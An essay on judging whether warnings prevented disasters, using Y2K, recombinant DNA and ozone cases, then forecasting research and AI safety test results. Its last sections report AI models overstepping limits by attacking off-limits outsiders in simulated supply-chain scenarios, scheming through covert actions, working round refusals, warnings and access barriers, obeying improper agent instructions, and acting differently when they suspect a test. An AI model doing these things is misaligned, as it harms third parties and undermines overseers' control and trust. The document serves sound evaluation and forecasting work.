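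Countries that started late also found the job cheaper. In 1996, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. People expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but according to Thomas, automated tools brought it down to a few pennies. The Senate committee suspects that people abroad did more work in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realized. Many also set their clocks back, which postponed the problem at very little cost.

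It is also unclear that Italy did so little. IDC estimated that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, half the $195 spent in the United States that year. Telephone lines are a rough substitute for computers, which nobody had counted. But the United States had started much earlier, and IDC put its total spending at $134 billion, about $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the Americans spent eight times as much per line for a result that looked about the same. American spending may have paid for some of the tools that made Italy's repairs cheap, though it is hard to believe these accounted for most of the difference.

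Another reply is that some countries had fewer vulnerable systems. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. If anything, he says, countries with older computers should have had more trouble. Russia is a more complicated case. Umpleby reports that monitoring systems at Russian and Ukrainian reactors had the year 2000 bug, and that American and European organizations helped repair essential equipment. Operators ran some conventional power stations by hand.

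South Korea is harder to explain this way, because it was a modern industrial country. Anderson heard that companies there were doing nothing while BT and Unilever each spent hundreds of millions of pounds, although they all used similar equipment. He thought either the British were wasting their money or the Koreans were heading for severe disruption. South Korea's troubles in January 2000 were mostly minor, such as a court that summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. That supports the skeptics, unless Korean companies made a lot of repairs in 1999 that Anderson hadn't heard about.

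The last reply is that engineers found real faults when they set clocks forward. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility did this with a reactor's computers, which failed to recognize the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler plant, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Other tests found few faults. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts predicted that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

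Quiggin accepts that there were real faults but disagrees about what would have happened if people had left them alone. He argues that a reactor that shuts down is usually safe, and that somebody can open a jammed door. This seems right for most systems, but people can only fix a failure they notice. The British hospital computers kept producing believable test results until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had Down's syndrome. In a comment on one of Quiggin's articles, a programmer who had worked on laboratory systems in Australia remembered finding faults before 2000 that would have affected a company serving millions of patients.

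The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs to critical systems, and Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche's international work on the bug, accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Repairs to systems in hospitals, banks and power stations were probably worth making, and a large part of the remaining money was probably wasted, though nobody can say how much. It's also unclear how many of the patches suppliers would have written without the public alarm, just to avoid lawsuits.

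Researchers could have answered many of these questions in January 2000 by asking a few thousand randomly chosen organizations in Italy, South Korea and Britain what they had repaired, when, and what broke. Instead, 32 countries told the official international centre that they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. The Senate committee lists failures at more than 15% of French small businesses and about 5% of British private firms, but these figures may not count the same things.

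Few people had any reason to pay for a better study. A manager who had ordered expensive repairs could cite the lack of trouble as proof that they worked. Quiggin says Australia's official report ran to 17 pages and did not attempt to compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K*, written twenty-five years after the event, he thinks the argument will never be resolved. He is probably right, since most of the unrepaired systems were scrapped long ago.

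### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer genes among people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

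In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or adding DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but they wanted time to find out whether the experiments could harm people. Scientists generally respected the moratorium.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on how dangerous an experiment might be. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments at all. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the research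 it funded.

No epidemic came from recombinant DNA research, and biologists also tested the danger directly. If they hadn't, people might still be arguing about it as they do about the year 2000 bug.

Researchers first studied K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Volunteers in Britain swallowed it, and it usually died out in their guts within days. In 1977 infectious disease specialists reviewed the evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to enable K-12 to cause an epidemic, because it lacks many of the abilities needed to spread from person to person.

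Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH then tried to create something close to the feared accident. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, and put its DNA into K-12 inside a high-security laboratory. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. In their main tests, published in 1979, the bacteria didn't infect the mice. Some forms of the recombinant DNA could cause infection when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

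Critics objected that this was one virus in one strain of bacteria, but basic research gave another reason to worry less. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that have to be cut out before the gene can work. Bacteria generally can't do this, so an animal gene copied straight into a bacterium would often do nothing.

The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. If strict containment had been preventing a common kind of harm, that harm should have appeared once scientists were doing far more experiments with far less protection. It didn't, and this is much stronger evidence that the danger was small than the absence of harm under the strict rules was.

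Participants still disagreed about whether the alarm had been justified. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but soon came to regard the scare as a mistake. Berg accepted that the feared harms hadn't appeared, but in *Nature* in 2008 he still defended the caution and thought that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves.

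Berg and Watson more or less agreed about the danger but disagreed about the policy. Berg seems right about the moratorium, which lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Watson has a better case against the guidelines, which burdened laboratories for years. But the people who raised the alarm also helped bring about the tests that showed the danger was exaggerated. Those tests were also safety work, and they mainly showed that much of the other safety work was unnecessary.

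The experiments of the 1970s showed that E. coli K-12 carrying foreign DNA was unlikely to start an epidemic, but they couldn't show that every genetic experiment was safe. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, had made it deadly even to some vaccinated mice.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift upwards, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

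*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction, and a second reaction frees it to destroy another, so a single atom can destroy thousands. Chemists could check both reactions in a laboratory, but at first nobody had observed CFCs causing a large loss of ozone in the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, disputed the theory but promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence proved convincing.

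In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen by about a third. The original theory hadn't predicted this hole. Chemists found that icy clouds in the polar winter turn chlorine into more reactive forms, which then destroy ozone when sunlight returns. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was high, which was hard to explain unless chlorine was destroying the ozone.

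Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and later strengthened it to ban nearly all production of CFCs. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked around the end of the 1990s and has since declined, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. A hole still opens over Antarctica every year, and scientists expect ozone there to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

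PJ Media's list of scares that came to nothing includes ozone depletion, which partly came true. Scientists could measure the damage before the controls on CFCs and the fall in chlorine afterwards. They could also detect cheating. When one kind of CFC began declining more slowly than expected after 2012, researchers traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

Because the chemistry is well understood, researchers can also estimate what would have happened without controls. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Nobody can observe that world, but anyone who rejects the result would have to say which part of the chemistry or which assumption was wrong. The assumption about growth is the easiest to question, since companies might have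 found substitutes and American shoppers had begun avoiding CFC sprays before any ban. There is little doubt that the danger was real, though people can still disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves.

### Why some of these arguments ended

Each case provided a different kind of evidence about a different risk. Countries and firms that made few repairs before 2000 served as a comparison group. They could have shown the baseline risk, meaning what happens when people rely on ordinary maintenance, but they also benefited from other people's repairs, and nobody recorded what they had done themselves. A comparison between careful and careless AI developers could run into the same problem if they share methods.

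A direct test, like the mouse experiment, measures the danger with few safeguards in place, which is close to the raw risk. This worked for recombinant DNA because scientists could specify the accident they feared and reproduce something like it in a sealed laboratory. For the year 2000 bug, a company could test its own systems directly by setting their clocks forward, but nobody could stage the collapse of every computer system in a country, so no test could show how thousands of simultaneous failures would affect one another.

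Scientists had measured each step by which CFCs from spray cans and other products led to the ozone hole. They could therefore estimate both the danger and the effect of the controls without observing a world that had kept using CFCs. This is the most convincing evidence of the three cases, but it is also the hardest to get, and some of it came from luck. British scientists had started measuring ozone in Antarctica in the 1950s as part of a general study of the atmosphere, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged ozone.

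## Forecasts that could separate the explanations in advance

Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe that never comes can say that the warnings prevented it, so a skeptic can fairly ask what would show that the forecast was wrong.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock studied how experts explain their wrong forecasts. From the 1980s onwards, he asked 284 professional political commentators and advisers to put probabilities on events such as the fall of the Soviet Communist Party and the break-up of Canada. When he went back to those who had been wrong, their defences fell into seven kinds. Both sides of the AI debate could use all seven, as in these invented examples.

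| Defence | A warner, after no catastrophe | A skeptic, after a serious disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions of my forecast weren't met | I meant if nobody acted, and people acted | I meant if developers took normal care, and this one didn't |
| Something from outside interfered | A war cut off the supply of chips | A hostile government got hold of the model |
| I was almost right | One alert engineer saved us | One routine update would have stopped it |
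| I was only wrong about the timing | The next generation of AI will do it | The fix was a year away |
| Nobody can predict such things | AI is too complicated to forecast | AI is too complicated to forecast |
| It was the right mistake to make | Too much fear is safer than too little | Panic would have cost more than this did |
| Something unlikely happened | I gave us a 20% chance, and it came up | I said 1%, and 1% isn't zero |

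"The warnings worked" is an example of the first defence, because it turns a plain forecast into one that applied only if nobody acted.

Some of these defences are sound. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by about one percentage point, so experts who had expected Canada to break up were almost right. But Tetlock found that people used the defences mainly when they had been wrong, and most of all when they had also been confident. He borrowed a distinction between hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. Hedgehogs used the defences more than foxes and made worse forecasts.

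Skeptics of AI risk can also explain away a failed forecast by reclassifying the harm. If someone uses AI to design a virus that kills a million people, a skeptic can call it ordinary misuse, since people misuse every technology. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, a skeptic can call it a security failure. These descriptions may be accurate, and may even help prevent the next case. But a skeptic who predicted that AI would not cause a catastrophe would still have been wrong, unless they had excluded misuse beforehand.

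### Saying beforehand what would count

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, is a good test case. If the events in it never happen, fear may have distorted the forecast, or publishing it may have led people to prevent them. How would we expect the evidence to differ between the two cases?

A warning can only work by changing what people do. In the scenario, companies automate AI research, progress speeds up, and a system with the wrong goals gains power and uses it. If companies spend as much as they can on automating research and fail, the warning deserves no credit, because nobody held back. If automation works and a company then restricts access to a dangerous model, recording at the time that it did so because of the danger, the warning has a much stronger claim to credit. The early steps, which the warning did little to change, are therefore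 worth scoring separately from the final disaster.

Skeptics and people who warn of catastrophe should both say in advance how likely they think it is with and without safety work. Someone who warns of catastrophe might put the chance at 30% without safety work and 5% with it, while a skeptic might say 1% either way. The person giving the warning should also say how much safety work would be enough. Otherwise, after an uneventful transition, they could credit any amount of it, however small, with preventing catastrophe.

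Forecasters should also write down all their forecasts, because people tend to remember a warning that came true and forget the others on the same list. Someone who names twenty dangers and is right about one can seem prescient, while someone who correctly said the other nineteen would come to nothing gets little credit.

Tetlock tried something similar with his experts. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how likely it was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival's view was right. The two answers gave him a likelihood ratio, so he could calculate how far each expert should change their mind. When the outcome favored the rival's view, experts usually changed their minds much less than their own estimates required. Writing forecasts down therefore lets others see how far people should have changed their minds, even when those people don't admit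 it to themselves.

### What each explanation predicts

This table lists what we should expect to observe under each of the four explanations. Safeguards-off tests, in which testers remove some or all of an AI system's protections, have two rows because the result depends on which protections they remove. Within a row, cells with the same symbol contain roughly the same prediction.

| Observation | The danger was small | Ordinary engineering sufficed | Safety work prevented it | We were lucky |
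|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with every protection removed | Little dangerous behaviour | Dangerous behaviour † | Dangerous behaviour † | Dangerous behaviour † |
| Test with only the safety work removed | Little dangerous behaviour † | Little dangerous behaviour † | Dangerous behaviour ‡ | Dangerous behaviour ‡ |
| Careless developers compared with careful ones | About as few serious incidents † | About as few serious incidents † | More serious incidents | About as many serious incidents |
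| Near misses as AI becomes more capable | Stay rare | Rise, then fall as developers fix faults; routine checks stop them | Rise; safeguards that came from warnings stop them | Rise; chance stops many of them |
| Cutting safety work | No change † | No change † | More near misses and more harm | Little change, because the work did little † |

A test with every protection removed can show whether the danger was small, but it can't separate the other three explanations. Skeptics who expect ordinary engineering to keep AI safe also expect a completely unprotected system to be dangerous. Testing their claim requires removing the safety work and leaving the ordinary engineering in place. The two sides would first have to agree on which measures count as safety work, and they would probably disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

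Comparing developers can separate the explanations only if the careless ones haven't benefited from the careful ones' work, as Italy may have benefited from other countries' Y2K repairs.

Near misses are the hardest to count. They will rise if more people use AI, even if it gets no more dangerous, and they will seem to rise if companies start looking for them. Counting them per million hours of use would help correct for growth in use. Recording what kept each one from causing harm would also help, because explanations that predict the same number of near misses differ on this.

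The last row suggests that cutting safety work would be a poor way to settle the argument, because little would change under three of the four explanations. An uneventful year after the cuts would count against the claim that safety work had been preventing a catastrophe, but it wouldn't distinguish luck from the skeptics' explanations. The effects may also be slow to appear, because models trained before the cuts would keep any benefits of the earlier safety work.

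We can still learn far more from a test than from the outcome. Suppose we give each explanation a 25% chance, then run a test with only the safety work removed, and the transition later passes quietly. The chances of dangerous behaviour in the test are invented, and the chances of a quiet outcome are the ones used earlier (99%, 98%, 95% and 50%).

| Explanation | Chance of dangerous behaviour in the test | After a quiet outcome alone | Quiet outcome, and the test found danger | Quiet outcome, and the test found none |
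|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | 5% | 29% | 4% | 45% |
| Ordinary engineering sufficed | 10% | 29% | 7% | 42% |
| Safety work prevented it | 80% | 28% | 58% | 9% |
| We were lucky | 80% | 15% | 31% | 5% |

The skeptics' two explanations start with a combined probability of 50%. The outcome alone raises it to 58%, while adding the test result moves it to either 11% or 87%. The difficulty is getting both sides to accept numbers like those in the second column before anyone runs the test.

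### The search for a question that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tried to find questions like this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

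The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not have counted, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they came to think such a takeover was more likely.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change someone's mind about the long-run risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Everyone spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 and about an hour on each of four.

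The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they stayed so far apart, because in a survey at the end each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well.

The concerned forecasters changed their estimates only slightly as a group, but six lowered theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One halved their estimate from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. They were forecasting the risk that would remain after precautions, so they lowered their estimates when they expected more precautions. If no catastrophe comes, they can say that the warnings worked and point to forecasts from 2023 that had already begun to allow for this.

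The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group will conclude that the most advanced models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A yes requires all three abilities, so an escape like the one OpenAI's agents made in July 2026 wouldn't settle the question alone. For two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the question would narrow the disagreement by a typical amount.

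| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of testers finding these abilities at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. On average, learning the answer would bring them about one percentage point closer, roughly 5% of the gap. They would move further apart if testers did find the abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Most of the agreement would come from Yael becoming less worried if testers didn't find them.

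A forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts you might make later, weighted by how likely you are to make each one. Although a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could change their mind a great deal, they therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will push their estimate above 1%.

The other questions show why it is hard to write a shared list of tests. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. The median skeptic's would not change, so Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to widen the disagreement. Each group would learn most from hearing that people who already share its views had changed their minds.

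Participants also disagreed at times about which way the evidence pointed. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely and eight would think it less likely. Some thought such growth would mean AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would mean people had learned to control it. Answers to a question about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first, differed sharply between versions. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both happened. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Differences in wording may explain some of this, but it's also plausible that a disaster seems worse before people consider how others would respond to it.

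The study was small, and nobody had used its measures on questions about AI before, so the 5% is a rough figure. Participants also never said how they would react if several surprising things happened together. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the later journal version of the study.

The institute has also tried to write better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Each interview produced a tree of events that would raise or lower the person's estimate of the risk, with later questions depending on the answers to earlier ones. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from each question. By their estimates, the questions that resolved by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, though forecasters would have learned very little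 about extinction from those popular questions.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, from which it recruited the skeptics, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

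This record should worry skeptics who put the risk by 2100 near zero because they expect AI to develop slowly, as several in the study did. It matters less to skeptics who think any AI, however capable, would find it difficult to kill everyone. Sk​eptics and concerned participants both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

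The two groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to an outcome at least as bad as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable. So even if the skeptics in this study are entirely right about 2100, they still see a substantial chance of serious harm later.

### What two rival camps both expect

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop attended by people who wrote it and people who wrote *AI 2027*. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*,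 which Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, had drafted. It lists eleven points of agreement.

The two camps share several forecasts. Both think AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They think "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029.

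An ordinary-looking 2029 would therefore fit both camps' forecasts, as would AI mastering the benchmarks, so neither outcome would vindicate one camp over the other. If AI were independently making scientific discoveries well before 2029, both camps' forecasts would have been too cautious.

When *AI 2027* was published, three of its authors had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, these had become 2030, 2035 and 2033. They announced the change before any of the original dates had passed, as forecasters should when they learn something, although it may look like Tetlock's timing defence. Their revisions would be harder to excuse if the dates kept moving back by a year every year.

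Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would prove them wrong. They accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years of that statement. They don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

These forecasts are mostly about speed, though, and the speed of AI progress wouldn't show whose work prevented harm. AI could arrive quickly and turn out to be harmless, or arrive slowly and need a great deal of safety work. The two camps also agree about safety more than their reputations suggest. According to the statement in Asterisk, both think that alignment is unsolved and deserves research, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. If governments and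 companies follow this advice and nothing terrible happens, Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't claim that ordinary engineering had been enough.

The two sides' real disagreement about safety is still whether monitoring and other outside controls could contain AI much more capable than people. Each side could forecast how often a deliberately misaligned model would get past a given set of controls, and how that rate would change as models become more capable.

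The two sides would first need to agree on the measurements. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people were adopting AI slowly. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that adoption was fast and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Both sides' figures could be accurate, since a doctor can change a patient's treatment after a one-minute question. In the joint statement, the two sides said they were working on measures that would show which future was coming, and those measures would have to settle disputes like this one.

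### Forecasts about a world without safety work

The forecast that would best separate the explanations is the chance of catastrophe if people do no more safety work, but nobody can score it once they do some. Forecasting sites usually cancel a conditional question when its condition isn't met, so someone who had put the chance at 30% would be proved neither right nor wrong.

Asking people how much their estimates depend on safety measures doesn't solve this problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if a set of AI regulations passed and about 28% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered both the effect of the regulations and what their passage would imply about the world. Governments might regulate because AI had become frightening, or because they had become more competent in general. The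 ten-point difference therefore mixes the effect of the rules with the reasons for passing them.

A company might cut its safety team because its models seem unusually safe. We would then learn little about what the team had been doing from a year without incidents after the cuts. Cuts made for an unrelated reason, such as running out of money, would provide better evidence.

People can score many smaller forecasts about cases where safety measures are minimal or absent. A laboratory can remove the safety training from one copy of a model. A developer may release a model with hardly any safety work, and some countries may have no rules for AI. In each case, skeptics and supporters of safety work can say beforehand what they expect to happen.

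Choosing at random which systems go without a safeguard would be better still. Suppose a company runs 200 low-stakes AI agents and switches off an extra safety monitor for a random half of them. A skeptic might expect about five incidents in each half, while a warner might expect five with the monitor and twenty without it. Because the split was random, a large difference would probably be due to the monitor. Nobody should do this with a system that could cause a catastrophe, so the method is best suited to low-stakes systems.

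Several small forecasts can together provide strong evidence. Suppose there are ten independent tests, and the warner expects a 60% chance of dangerous behaviour in each while the skeptic expects 20%. If the behaviour appears in six tests, the results favour the warner by about 46 to 1. If it appears in two, they favour the skeptic by about 28 to 1. Ten tests of the same model wouldn't be independent, so the real ratios would be lower. By comparison, a quiet transition favours a forecast of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over one of 10% by only about 1.1 to 1.

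Forecasting scores can't establish whether a model's misbehavior in a laboratory could lead to the end of civilization, so a skeptic could lose all ten bets and still say that none of the models could have killed anyone. The best protection against this is to ask both sides beforehand how much losing would change their estimates. If the skeptic would stay at 0.1% after ten losses, or the warner at 30%, they have picked the wrong tests or are not open to persuasion, and it is useful to know that before running the tests.

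## What tests and incidents show about AI systems so far

Skeptics and advocates of safety work did not agree on a list of tests before the first results came in, so each side interprets the results in its own way. Most of the best evidence is about hacking, because testers can build an imitation company network and let an AI attack it without harming anyone.

Testers have to measure what an AI system can do separately from what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, could open your front door, but you don't worry about him because he shows no sign of wanting to.

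### Tests with the safeguards off

A commercial AI model usually has several layers of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and keep to its task. Separate programs called classifiers scan its activity and block anything dangerous. Sealed computing environments called sandboxes keep it away from other systems, and monitoring alerts people who can shut it down. A test run with safeguards off may remove only some of these layers.

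In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing AI models on Zero Energy, an imitation company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 in computing. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

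The test was easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' protections against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

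Even so, the result weakens the argument that raw risk is low because AI won't be able to do much harm. Sol was only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra. Skeptics can reply that breaking into one company is far less than ending civilization, and that Zero Energy tests none of the steps in between.

AISI had already studied how Astra tends to behave. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented scenarios in which a model is working on a hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access happens to be on. The instructions list the machines the model may attack. The researchers tested whether it would instead attack outsiders, such as the maintainers of free software that the target uses. (A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with something it depends on.) Other AI models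 simulated every system and person involved, so no real people were at risk.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, Astra reached the last stage of an attack on outsiders, trying to deliver malicious code, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The 29.2% includes attempts that the simulated maintainers blocked. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. Adding a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49.

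We would need to run the same scenarios with the classifiers on to separate the effect of Astra's training from that of its classifiers. Souly and colleagues ran all of theirs with the classifiers off. They think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The rate would fall from about 29% to 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks, but only to about 23% if they stopped 20%.

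Even with that number, the two sides could disagree about what it meant. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections because the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own rules for severe dangers, so the protections look like safety work. But any company selling a tool that could break into its customers' networks would also have legal reasons to add protections.

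The result is evidence of a hazard, because a model that behaved this way on the open internet could do expensive damage. But it is far from showing that a catastrophe was close. Astra was acting to finish an exercise, and its attempts often stalled early, for example when it couldn't open an account under a false name. People can also usually repair the damage from one piece of tampered software.

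Astra may also have attacked because it thought nothing was real. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document about the model's safety tests, AISI says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that its targets are simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting against real people.

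The system card also gives results from what seems to be an earlier round of the same test, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI made its simulation more realistic before publishing the 29.2% figure. Because the rate more than doubled between versions, it is a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack in other settings, but neither result supports the claim that it never would.

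### Before and after safety training

The cleanest way to measure the effect of safety training is to test a model before and after it. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting important information. In tests designed to elicit such actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

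OpenAI was already selling o3, so the 13% is roughly the misbehaviour that remained after ordinary engineering and the company's usual safety training. That makes it one of the few results relevant to baseline risk, though it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, in tests designed to provoke it.

The models sometimes noticed they were being tested. When the researchers made a model more aware of this, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Some of the improvement measured in tests may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

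OpenAI has also compared Sol with Astra, its successor, on a range of tests. The table adds the AISI result for contrast.

| What the testers measured | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted beside a nearly impossible task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
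| Followed improper instructions on a message board for AI agents | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harm in realistic office work, with the usual rules on asking permission | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something seriously objectionable in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

This comparison of two products can't isolate the effect of safety training, because Astra is more capable than Sol and OpenAI changed many things between them, including the training data and how it graded the model's behaviour. Still, AISI's result points in the opposite direction from all six of OpenAI's.

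Ability may be part of the explanation. Sol sometimes ran out of time before it reached the later stages of an attack, so Astra may have got further. The tests also differ in how much they resemble trouble that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI built the planted-target test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, using the kind of problem the agents had been working on then. It says it didn't train Astra on traps like these, only against cheating in general. But the improvement is complete in that test and only about twofold in everyday coding work, where serious misbehaviour was already rare (73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks). This could mean that the training taught Astra to avoid familiar-looking traps, though the evidence isn't good enough to settle it.

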